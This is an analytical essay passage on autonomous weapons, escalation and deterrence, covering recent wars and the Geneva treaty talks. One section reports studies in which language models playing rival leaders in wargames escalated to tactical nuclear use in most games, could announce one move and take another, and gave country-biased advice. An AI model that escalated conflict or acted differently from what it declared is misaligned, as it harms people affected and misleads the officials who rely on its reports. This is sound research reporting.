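| 1 | 13 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 387 | About 50,000, if the stocks lasted |

If an officer takes three minutes to investigate and order a halt, by then the exchange in the first row has almost ended by itself and the one in the last row has become a battle. Speed determines how much happens before anyone can intervene, but the rule for replying determines whether the exchange grows at all. A navy could choose a cautious rule, but its rival cannot see that rule and may choose a more aggressive one for fear of losing its drones.

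Writers on autonomous weapons often compare this to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, and an article in Small Wars Journal warns of a flash crash on the battlefield. According to a joint report by the two American financial regulators, a large investor's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster as trading volume rose, regardless of price. Fast trading programs at other firms bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points that day and soon recovered most of the loss.

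The crash shows that programs can cause a disaster together even when each does what its owner intended. But the exchange stopped the slide by pausing trade in the contracts for five seconds, and nobody could pause two enemy forces that way. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of the worst trades, whereas a navy cannot get a sunk ship back. Trading programs also interact every day, so firms learn how they affect each other, while the software of two hostile navies might interact for the first time in a crisis.

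Runaway escalation between automated systems is in some ways a greater danger in financial markets than on the battlefield. A sell order arrives almost instantly, but a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour takes 24 seconds to cover one kilometre and four minutes to cover ten, so officers have some time to intervene when two swarms start far apart. Stocks of drones also run out, which limits how long the escalation can continue. Machine-speed escalation is most plausible where the forces are already close together or use missiles, lasers or cyberattacks. In no known battle have two autonomous forces set each other off, so the argument for this risk is based on reasoning and war games.

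### A wargame at RAND

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes a wargame set in a future where armed forces widely use AI and autonomous weapons. Teams played the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea in a crisis, and could choose how much freedom to give their machines.

The players signaled resolve by giving the machines more freedom, much as Sacks later suggested. But the speed of the autonomous systems also led to escalation the players didn't intend.

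Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, though replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones need not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. They expect machines to be worse than people at reading signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. For example, a ship that slows and turns its guns away may be offering a truce, but software that recognises only ships and distances would not detect the offer.

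This was one game, so it cannot show how likely such escalation is. The organisers also had to decide how the machines would behave, because no armed forces like these existed. Faster or more aggressive machines would have produced more escalation. The most useful evidence is that the players themselves chose the riskier settings, for reasons a real government might share.

### Language models in simulated crises

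Researchers have since put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the leaders' place. In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its rival's next move, announced its own, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

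At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model surrendered or gave a rival everything it wanted. Simulated accidents, in which an action went further than the model had chosen, occurred in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. The effect of deadlines is relevant to autonomous weapons because faster weapons give leaders less time to decide.

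Other experiments suggest that small changes can reduce this tendency. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of a language model run eight invented countries and found that all five models they tested tended to escalate, sometimes in ways that were hard to predict. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter repeated the exercise in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) with two changes that users could make without technical expertise, and escalation fell substantially. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. The result is encouraging for an army that sets up its own model carefully, but a rival may not take the same care.

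The choice of model also matters. In another 2025 study, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Some, such as Qwen2 and one version of Llama, recommended more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The models also tended to recommend milder actions to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain, and an official relying on one of them might never notice this difference.

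These experiments provide little evidence about weapons. The software in the Zaporizhzhia drone looked for propane tanks and did not weigh threats and concessions. Language models are more likely to influence war by advising military staff or drafting options for a minister. The models in the games had no voters or dead citizens to consider, and they may have had no reason to treat the crisis as more than a story. Payne's games had no human players for comparison, so we cannot tell from them whether people would have done better under the same rules.

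### Human error as the baseline

Supporters of AI weapons say they should be compared with soldiers, who get tired, frightened and angry, rather than with perfection. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. Crew members had reported that the plane was descending towards them, but the ship's computers had correctly recorded that it was climbing, and better use of the computers' data would have saved the passengers.

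AI guidance may also reduce stray explosions. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) reports CSIS's finding that software that guides a drone through its final approach raises hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. One or two drones can then achieve what previously took eight or nine, so perhaps seven fewer crash elsewhere. This is a good argument for AI-enabled weapons, but a person has already chosen the target in these attacks, so the finding does not show that software would choose targets well.

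A weapon with a lower error rate can still make more mistakes if it is used more often. Suppose pilots hit the wrong target in 4 per cent of 1,000 strikes, which is 40 mistakes. If software halves that rate but the army uses it to carry out 5,000 strikes, 100 will hit the wrong target. A flaw in the software may also cause the same mistake in every drone that runs it, whereas one pilot's tiredness affects only that pilot's strikes. However, engineers who find the flaw can correct it in every drone at once, while retraining all of an army's pilots takes much longer.

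Uncrewed weapons may also slow escalation. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute because a general told him it would probably kill 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of a drone. He might have chosen differently if Iran had killed a pilot.

A machine can also wait in situations where a crew would fire to protect itself. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming at them. If nobody had been at the site, a commander could have ordered the software to hold fire until somebody had checked the target, at the risk of losing a radar. An army can set that rule much more easily for a lone boat or drone than for a battery that protects a city, where waiting too long could let a real missile through.

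## Whether such weapons deterred anyone in recent wars

If AI weapons prevent wars, some government must have decided not to attack because of them. As with any deterrent, such decisions leave little trace. Wars are easy to observe, but deterrence failed at least in part in each of them, so studying only wars would miss any cases in which these weapons prevented one.

Wars can still show which attacks an arsenal did not prevent, and whether the attackers held back from something worse. Nearly all the drones in recent wars had a pilot or flew to coordinates that somebody entered before launch. These wars therefore provide some evidence about whether cheap, uncrewed weapons discourage attacks, but little about whether a government would fear an autonomous weapon that needs no order to fire.

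### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and attacked it on 7 May. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by Christopher Clary, a political scientist at the University at Albany, reconstructs the next four days. Both countries had nuclear weapons, and for the first time each used drones to damage the other. Clary estimates that fewer than 200 people died in total and warns that each government made claims nobody can confirm.

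| When | Who attacked | Main weapons | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | India | Cruise missiles, glide bombs, guided artillery, drones | Nine sites hit, though India probably lost several aircraft |
| Night of 7–8 May | Pakistan, which denied it | Many drones, mostly basic ones | Very little damage in the 15 places India named |
| Morning of 8 May | India | Harpy and Harop drones, with decoys | Four soldiers injured and probably one radar damaged in Lahore |
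| Night of 8–9 May | Both | More drones | India said it destroyed another radar |
| Night of 9–10 May | Both | India: cruise missiles and drones. Pakistan: larger drones and ballistic missiles | Damage at several Pakistani air bases; India admitted limited damage at four sites |

Neither country's stock of drones stopped the other from attacking, but air defences did hold both sides back. Clary found no evidence that a crewed aircraft from either country entered the other's airspace, even on the last night, and he takes this as a sign of how seriously each side viewed the other's defences. This was deterrence by denial, but it changed only how the two countries attacked, because drones and long-range missiles let each of them strike without sending a pilot over the border.

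India also tried to deter Pakistan by using drones. On 8 May it attacked air-defence radars with them and announced that it had responded "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Clary thinks India's strikes followed Schelling's idea that a limited display of the power to hurt makes an enemy expect worse. Each radar India destroyed would also have made its next air raid safer.

Pakistan's government had denied its own attack, so the Indian drone strikes looked to the Pakistani public like fresh aggression. India's targets included Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's largest cities, while Pakistan had reportedly aimed at smaller ones. Pakistan attacked again that night. By 9 May India's commanders had decided to strike "where it would hurt", and their air marshal later cited Pakistan's "relentless" drone attacks as the reason. The drones did almost no damage, but they helped bring on the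 heaviest strikes of the crisis.

The Harpy is an autonomous weapon, so if the reports are right, one nuclear power attacked another's territory with autonomous weapons, and neither country lost control of the fighting as a result. This is only mildly reassuring, because a Harpy looks for one narrow kind of target and people had hours between waves of drones to decide whether to send the next one.

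### The stability-instability paradox

Nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting either. If the stability-instability paradox holds, they limited it but also made it easier to start. The Modern War Institute's *The Logics of Military Force*, by West Point researchers Margulies and Sullivan, explains the reasoning. A state that uses a nuclear weapon can expect nuclear retaliation, so its threat to use one is credible only when its survival or another vital interest is at stake. Its rival knows this and can fight over lesser matters with conventional weapons, as long as both understand what would lead to nuclear use.

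The calculation from the first section shows how nuclear weapons make a small attack safe enough to consider, and how drones reduce the losses enough for leaders to launch it. Suppose that nuclear retaliation would do a state 10,000 units of harm. If the state invaded its rival's heartland, it might put the chance of retaliation at 10 per cent. The expected loss would be 1,000, more than any conquest could be worth. If it only raided a few radar sites, it might put the chance at one in 10,000, which makes the expected loss just 1. Now suppose that such a raid is worth 20 to its leaders, who want to look strong at home. If they have to send crewed aircraft and expect losses of 25, they don't attack. If drones cut the losses to 10, they do.

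If the attacker thinks there is a one-in-500 chance that a raid will end in a nuclear strike, the expected loss from retaliation rises to 20 and the raid is no longer worthwhile. A weaker state therefore has a reason to keep its rival unsure of when it would use nuclear weapons. India has declared that it will not use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan has what the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* calls a "full-spectrum" posture, meant to deter attacks of every size. According to a Carnegie Endowment article (2026), most writing on nuclear deterrence draws on the US-Soviet rivalry and applies only partly to rivals with unequal arsenals and different doctrines.

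India seems to have grown less worried by Pakistan's posture. South Asian Voices (2025) traces India's responses to attacks it blamed on Pakistan, from a troop mobilisation in 2001 to raids across the line dividing Kashmir in 2016, a single air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019, and four days of strikes in 2025. This sequence fits the paradox well. The drones came too late to have started the trend, though they may have added to it.

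### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran had no nuclear weapons and relied on missiles, drones and armed allies such as Hezbollah in Lebanon to deter attacks. Its best-known drone, the Shahed-136, flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. Nobody steers it, but it is not an autonomous weapon because it doesn't choose its target.

For decades before 2024, neither Israel nor the United States openly bombed Iranian territory. Iran's arsenal may have been one reason, but fear of a long war and doubts about what bombing would achieve could also explain the restraint. In April 2024 Iran used the arsenal directly against Israel for the first time, sending about 170 drones along with cruise and ballistic missiles. Israel said that it and its allies stopped all the drones before they reached Israeli territory. The raid was the kind of open test that Sacks recommends, and it showed that defenders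 could stop the drones.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Iran launched roughly 1,000 drones in reply, and Israel said it stopped almost all of them. Dozens of Iran's ballistic missiles got through, however, and about 30 people died in Israel. If defences stop 99 of every 100 drones, an arsenal of 10,000 does no more damage than 100 unopposed ones, so Iran's threat of punishment depended mainly on its missiles.

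In February 2026 the United States began a much larger campaign against Iran, even though Iran still had drones and missiles. These weapons made attacking Iran harder, as the American shipments of counter-drone systems suggest, but not hard enough to deter the United States.

Perhaps no arsenal of this kind could have deterred the attacks on Iran. Israel and the United States said they were acting to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, and a government fighting a preventive war may accept heavy losses. But conventional weapons can deter even a preventive attack if the harm they threaten is severe and hard to stop. In 1994 the United States considered bombing a North Korean reactor and held back, partly because a war would have devastated Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. Iran had no target as close or as exposed.

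The campaign also bears on Karp and Zamiska's hope that American superiority in AI will keep the peace. The United States was far ahead of Iran in military AI, and it attacked Iran. A supporter could reply that the purpose is to deter attacks on America and its allies, and that Iran did not start either round of fighting. On that view, superiority protects the side that has it but does not prevent wars in general. Steckler judges that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the American air strikes but did not bring strategic success.

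### Russia and Ukraine

Ukraine owned armed drones before Russia invaded in February 2022. It had bought Turkish TB2s, which are piloted from the ground, and in October 2021 it used one against a howitzer in the east of the country. Anyone in Moscow who followed the war there knew about them. They did not prevent the invasion, but Ukraine had few of them and Russia had strong air defences, so this was a weak test of whether armed drones deter. Ukraine built its large drone force after deterrence had failed. Hung (2024) reports in a Duke University master's thesis, *The Small-State Drone Advantage*, that the country had seven drone manufacturers before the war and at least 80 two years later.

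After Russia learned to shoot down the TB2s, Ukraine turned to small, cheap drones and drone boats. Trinkunas and Lin credit emerging technologies of this sort with helping Ukraine wear down Russia's Black Sea Fleet and bombard Russian oil facilities. Some analysts had expected drones to matter little in wars between states. An older article in War on the Rocks argued that existing models were too easy to shoot down, though it said drones might stabilise some disputed borders.

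The best example of drones deterring an enemy in recent wars is the Russian fleet's retreat in the Black Sea. In 2023, after repeated attacks by drone boats and missiles, Russia moved most of its larger warships from Crimea to ports further east, and cargo ships returned to Ukraine's harbours without Russia's consent. Russia still had enough ships to enforce a blockade, but its commanders evidently thought they would lose too many. Taiwan hopes to deter China in a similar way before a war starts. However, Russia withdrew only after many months of attacks, and people rather than AI steered the boats.

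On land, drones have inflicted heavy losses on advancing forces but have not ended the advances. Trinkunas and Lin put Russian casualties at over one million and suggest that such losses may give other aggressors pause. That seems reasonable, since President Putin probably would not have invaded had he known how heavy the losses would be. But he has kept fighting despite them, and a leader who wants something that badly might also discount a warning beforehand. Neither side's drones had been able to stop the war by 2026, when autonomous strikes in it became public.

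Russia's nuclear weapons probably helped to keep NATO's own forces out of Ukraine. According to Trinkunas and Lin, the Biden administration seriously feared in the autumn of 2022 that Russia would use a battlefield nuclear weapon. But Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop Ukraine, which has none, from attacking Russian territory, including bombers that are part of Russia's nuclear forces.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near air bases inside Russia, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The targets included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials reportedly put the number at about 20. By Ukraine's account, pilots steered the drones over mobile-phone networks, and software could guide the final approach if the signal failed, which would make the drones AI-enabled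 but not autonomous.

Russia's published nuclear policy lists attacks that would disrupt its nuclear retaliation as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. But when Ukraine struck Russian bombers, Russia responded with a large conventional attack on Ukrainian cities, probably in part because the bombers were not essential to its second-strike capability. Its submarines and land-based missiles were untouched. The bombers had also been firing ordinary cruise missiles at Ukraine, which gave Ukraine an obvious reason to hit them unrelated to disarming Russia.

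The second reason would be harder to rely on elsewhere. Trinkunas and Lin warn that when the same aircraft, satellites or communication networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces, a state may mistake an attack on the conventional side for an attempt to disarm it. Russia had been at war with Ukraine for over three years and knew Ukraine had no nuclear weapons. If American drones had destroyed the same bombers, Russian leaders might have feared that a nuclear strike was coming. The attack therefore doesn't show that drones can safely strike nuclear forces, and it gives every nuclear state a reason to worry that trucks parked near its air bases could be carrying drones.

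Trinkunas and Lin suggest that if states without nuclear weapons can do this much damage to a nuclear power, fewer of them may want nuclear weapons of their own. Other governments may draw the opposite lesson, because Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s and its drones have not won back the land it has since lost.

### Restraint, luck or nuclear fear

Trinkunas and Lin observe that using new technologies in battle, including cyberattacks and long-range precision strikes, has not so far contributed to nuclear escalation. They think this may mean such weapons are useful below the nuclear threshold, but say it is too early to tell. Analysts of the May 2025 crisis disagree about why nobody crossed that threshold.

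A writer in The Wire credits the two governments' judgement, arguing that India and Pakistan recognised they had room to punish each other with conventional weapons and did not need nuclear threats. Some of their choices support this. India avoided military targets on the first day, and both accepted a ceasefire when either could have claimed the right to one more strike. Pakistan came closest to a nuclear signal on the last morning, when its military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled.

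Others think the two countries were lucky. One of India's last strikes hit the Nur Khan air base, just over a mile from the military headquarters responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. Clary said in an article carried by BusinessWorld that the strike may have looked more dangerous than India intended, and warned against concluding that such conflicts can safely stay conventional. On 9 May, American officials also received intelligence, still not public, that alarmed them enough to intervene. Luck also mattered during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Trinkunas and Lin retell Scott Sagan's account of a night when a bear at a base in Minnesota set off an alarm. The alert spread to an airfield in Wisconsin, where the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war had begun, and an officer realised the mistake just before nuclear-armed aircraft took off.

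Margulies and Sullivan mostly credit nuclear deterrence, which they think kept both countries' aims limited. The contrast between the three wars supports their view. India and Pakistan stopped after four days, while Russia has fought for more than four years against a country without nuclear weapons, and Iran's enemies attacked it twice. But the United States worked hard for the ceasefire in South Asia, and India had wanted to punish Pakistan rather than conquer it. Three cases are too few to separate these influences, and Margulies and Sullivan concede that the empirical support for the logic of nuclear deterrence is fairly sparse.

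The explanations overlap, since leaders may hold back because they fear nuclear war and still need luck to avoid an accident. But they have different implications for the next crisis. If each crisis carries a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance that at least one of ten crises ends that way is about 18 per cent. The first several would very probably end peacefully, and each peaceful ending would look like proof of restraint. Under all three explanations, something other than drones prevented a larger war.

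Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran matching wargames with national-security professionals to compare crises with and without drones. In *Wargame of Drones* (2018), he argues that drones lead governments to use force more often but help to limit escalation. Vercesi (2026), in *The Remote Revolution*, reports a talk in which Lin-Greenberg described an "escalation control effect", which makes incidents involving drones less likely to grow into wars, and a "moral hazard effect", named for the tendency to run more risks when there is less to lose. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says that drones have widened the range of situations in which leaders will use force, but that the confrontations do not necessarily escalate.

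The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan fits the first half of his argument better than the second. The two countries traded drones for two nights without attacking each other's cities in force, but India also cited the drones as its reason for striking Pakistani air bases. Drones may keep a single incident, such as the loss of one aircraft, from escalating more reliably than they contain a series of raids.

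### Statistical studies of drone ownership

Researchers could in principle avoid the bias of looking only at wars by comparing all states that have armed drones with all that lack them. Hung tried this in a thesis on small states between 2000 and 2020, checking whether each pair of countries was in an international crisis, violent or not, in each year. Hung expected small states with drones to have either fewer crises, because rivals would be more careful, or more, because the small states would feel bold enough to start them.

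Hung found no clear rise or fall in crises. Pairs of countries in which neither had used armed drones were in a crisis in about 3.8 per cent of the observations. In the simplest comparison, having drones was associated with a rise of 0.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. After Hung allowed for wealth, military strength, type of government and alliances, the estimated rise was 0.9 points, but the margin of error grew to about 4.5, wide enough to include both an almost complete end to crises and more than a doubling of them. Hung suggests that the two expected effects may cancel each other out, which is possible but cannot be established from these figures.

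Few records show when a state acquired its drones, so Hung counts possession from the state's first drone attack. A country that bought drones and deterred everyone without ever firing them would therefore count as having none. This is another serious weakness in the thesis, because if possession alone deters, such countries would be the best evidence of it.

Hung's data also end too early. According to Vision of Humanity's *How Drones Have Shaped the Nature of Conflict*, the number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023, and many of them began after the data end. Hung describes one war within the period that drones probably made more attractive. Azerbaijan had acquired TB2s before it attacked Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in September 2020, and in six weeks it won back much of the territory it had lost in the 1990s.

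Other studies look at violence inside countries. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, or Are They Counterproductive?* covers the 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2001 and 2019 and reports significantly less terrorism in countries with such programmes. The programmes included strikes as well as purchases, so some of the reduction may have come from killing groups' leaders rather than deterring the groups. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025), in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, argue that drones have made civil wars longer, deadlier and easier to start. Neither result is much evidence about deterrence between governments with armies and air defences.

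Research on overall military spending gives an idea of how large a deterrent effect to expect. Benmelech, an economist at Northwestern University, finds that higher spending reduces conflict between pairs of states, but that even sharp increases bring only modest gains in deterrence. Drones are a small part of most defence budgets. If their effect is also modest, researchers would need data on many more countries and years than they now have to distinguish it from zero.

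## Limiting possession or limiting use

Governments must make rules for AI weapons without knowing whether the weapons have deterred anyone, and which rules make sense depends on what they believe about possession. If a stored weapon is harmless, rules need only cover what happens once it is activated. If large stocks start arms races and tempt governments to strike first, a rule on use doesn't address the main danger. If stocks keep the peace, a ban on possession would remove the deterrent, but a ban on first use would not.

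### What earlier treaties forbid

Governments have tried all of these approaches with other weapons.

| Agreement | Making and keeping the weapon | Using it | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 (gas and germ weapons) | Allowed | Banned, though many states reserved a right to retaliate | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 (nuclear weapons) | Banned for all members except five | No rule | Yes, of nuclear material |
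| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Banned | Banned | Yes |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995 | Allowed, but members may not transfer them | Banned | None |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Banned | Banned, along with threats | Yes, of nuclear material |

Reservations to the Geneva Protocol turned it into a promise not to use gas first, which each side backed with its own stocks of gas. This worked between Germany and the Western Allies in the Second World War, but it failed where the victim had little to retaliate with. Italy had joined the protocol before it used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq had joined before it used gas against Iran in the 1980s.

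The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every step from developing chemical weapons to using them, and its members must destroy their stocks under inspection. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. Industry needs many of the same chemicals, so the convention defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose. A water company may keep chlorine, and inspectors check whether the amount fits the company's stated purpose. Members can still cheat. Syria joined in 2013, but international investigators concluded that its air force used sarin in 2017.

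The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits possession of nuclear weapons but does not ban their use. The five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep theirs, in return for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire one. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans both possession and use, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

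Between the two treaties, in 1996, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on the threat and use of nuclear weapons. The judges reasoned that if using force in a certain way is unlawful, so is threatening to use it that way. They found that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war. But they split seven to seven, and on the president's casting vote the court declined to say whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. Some governments had argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat. The court did not accept this as a general rule and said it depended on what the owner was preparing to do with them.

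The same reasoning would make it lawful to keep a stock of armed drones but unlawful to threaten a city's inhabitants with them. It would be harder to apply to a government that says nothing about its intentions. If that government owns a swarm that is good for little except killing crowds, the swarm's design may be the best evidence of what the government intends.

A treaty can also forbid deployment. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bars members from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone, but allows them to carry the weapons in submarines directly above it. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would address "latent warfare", the idea of hiding weapons near an enemy's ports before a war, and would not require any country to give up its drones.

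### The talks in Geneva

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In 2023 they asked their expert group to agree on "elements of an instrument", and left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair explained in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The report includes a description of the weapons, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risks and assign responsibility, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war.

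Russia and the United States weakened the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also refers only to the laws of war, while earlier drafts covered all international law. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a ban, but Austria's delegate also complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute".

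Removing design and development moves the text closer to the Geneva Protocol, because most of what remains concerns how armies use the weapons. The report keeps a paragraph on legal reviews, in which a state checks whether a weapon would be lawful. But according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that each state would conduct these reviews only as far as its existing obligations require. A government could build and store large numbers of autonomous drones without violating the text.

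The text's description of the weapons, by contrast, covers drones in storage, because it applies to any system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without human intervention and with loss of life. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari sees a further problem. Earlier drafts required a weapon's parts to be functionally integrated, as a launcher and its missile are, but the final version covers weapons and components "operating together". In a network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and the nearest weapon fire, and the combination may change with each attack. A radar could then count as part of an autonomous weapon because it can send data to one, and its owner might have to give it a legal review. The chair thought the new wording meant the same as the old.

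The review conference met from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia for the failure to start formal negotiations.

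Early on 21 November the conference settled on a compromise under which governments will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and the expert group will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said the decision amounted to "pushing the can down the road" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

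The compromise goes further than the previous mandate because governments have now agreed to work on an instrument rather than on elements of one. But it doesn't commit them to binding rules, and the states that blocked negotiations in 2026 can block them again in 2028.

### What the main states want

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing law already applies in full to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions in advance. He argued that such weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The United States also holds that existing law is enough. Turkey does not want the talks to lead to a binding treaty.

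Britain welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate with broad support, but did not commit to a treaty. China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. In 2018 its diplomats had said China would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Such a ban would let China keep its weapons as a deterrent, although China defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban would have covered few real ones.

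The ICRC (2026) wants a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". Because the ban would cover design as well as use, it would apply to a weapon before anyone activated it. The ICRC wants other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, which would include a tank but not a civilian lorry that soldiers had borrowed.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention. Governments did so for landmines and cluster bombs when the need for consensus blocked them, and agreed bans in 1997 and 2008. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. Russia says that work outside the convention would be counterproductive. A treaty without Russia, the United States and Israel might still make autonomous weapons less acceptable, but it would leave out most of the largest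 stocks, much as the 2017 nuclear treaty did.

### Why limits on possession are hard to check

An inspector can count missiles and weigh plutonium, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in a setting. Sampling makes a large arsenal easier to check. If a tenth of a state's drones carried forbidden software, an inspector who examined 30 at random would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if the owner could restore legal software before the inspector arrived, the inspector would find nothing even after examining every drone.

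An inspector could learn little from a drone's hardware about whether it can choose its own targets. The Russian drones tested over Zaporizhzhia carried a small commercial computer, which an inspector could look for by opening a drone. But drones that only lock on to a target a pilot has chosen may need much the same cameras and processors. A ban on the hardware would therefore also ban the AI-guided drones that both sides in Ukraine rely on, and neither would accept that during the war.

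Reading the software would be more informative, but few governments would let a rival do it. Turkey's delegate said that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data. The reluctance is partly commercial, but secrecy also keeps a rival from learning which decoys would fool the weapon.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check human control of weapons without revealing their software. Each weapon would record what its operator saw and did before an attack. The army would keep the record secret but give an international body a short code computed from it. After a suspicious attack, investigators could ask for the record and compute the code again. If the codes matched, nobody had altered the record.

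This would make it hard to invent a human decision afterwards, but it would not show whether the operator had thought about the target or pressed the button out of habit. An army could also fail to register an attack and blame a lost signal, or refuse to cooperate with investigators. The scheme would verify how a state uses its weapons, so a state that never attacked anyone would have no records to show.

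Supporters of limits on possession reply that a treaty can be useful without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has none, and most governments seem to have obeyed it. But the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret programme, which suggests that a state can't rely on such a treaty to restrain the rival it fears most.

A better approach is to limit features that inspectors can check. They can measure a drone's range and payload, count its launchers, and see whether a state has put drones near a border, whatever software the drones run. Such limits would ease the fear of a surprise attack, although they would also restrict piloted weapons. A ban on small anti-personnel swarms would be harder to check because their parts look like those of civilian drones. It might still discourage companies from selling finished weapons, and few governments could build thousands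 of them without suppliers.

### Why limits on use break in war

A limit on use needs no inspectors in peacetime, but governments have to keep it when they are most tempted to break it. Submarines are a discouraging precedent. Under rules that the main naval powers accepted by 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until its crew and passengers were safe, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. To obey, a submarine had to surface, which gave up its main advantage and exposed it to gunfire. Germany abandoned the rules early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted the German admiral Karl Dönitz but did not base his sentence on breaches of the submarine rules, partly because the Allies had fought in a similar way.

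A ban on using autonomous weapons would face similar pressure wherever jamming is heavy. In the Taiwan example, software that guided the drones cut off by jamming raised hits from 100 to 250. A commander who obeyed the ban would give up 60 per cent of his hits while the invasion fleet was crossing. He would also suspect the enemy of cheating, since a breach could easily go unnoticed.

Gas was easier to give up because it was clumsy, it could drift back over the soldiers who released it, and its victims could tell they had been gassed. This suggests that a limit on use will last longer if it forbids something of modest military value that the enemy can recognise. A rule against sending autonomous weapons into towns fits that description better than a rule against using them at all, because investigators can see where a drone struck even if its software is destroyed. Many armies could also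 accept a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, since their most urgent targets are vehicles, ships and radars, although infantry attacks in Ukraine show that they would be giving up a useful capability.

Defenders of limits on use can also point out that a rule can be worth having even if it is sometimes broken, as laws against murder are. Clear rules give prosecutors something to apply after a war and give allies a reason to withhold weapons from an army that breaks them. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators recovered the drone's code within weeks of the attack, but there was no specific ban to deter Russia.

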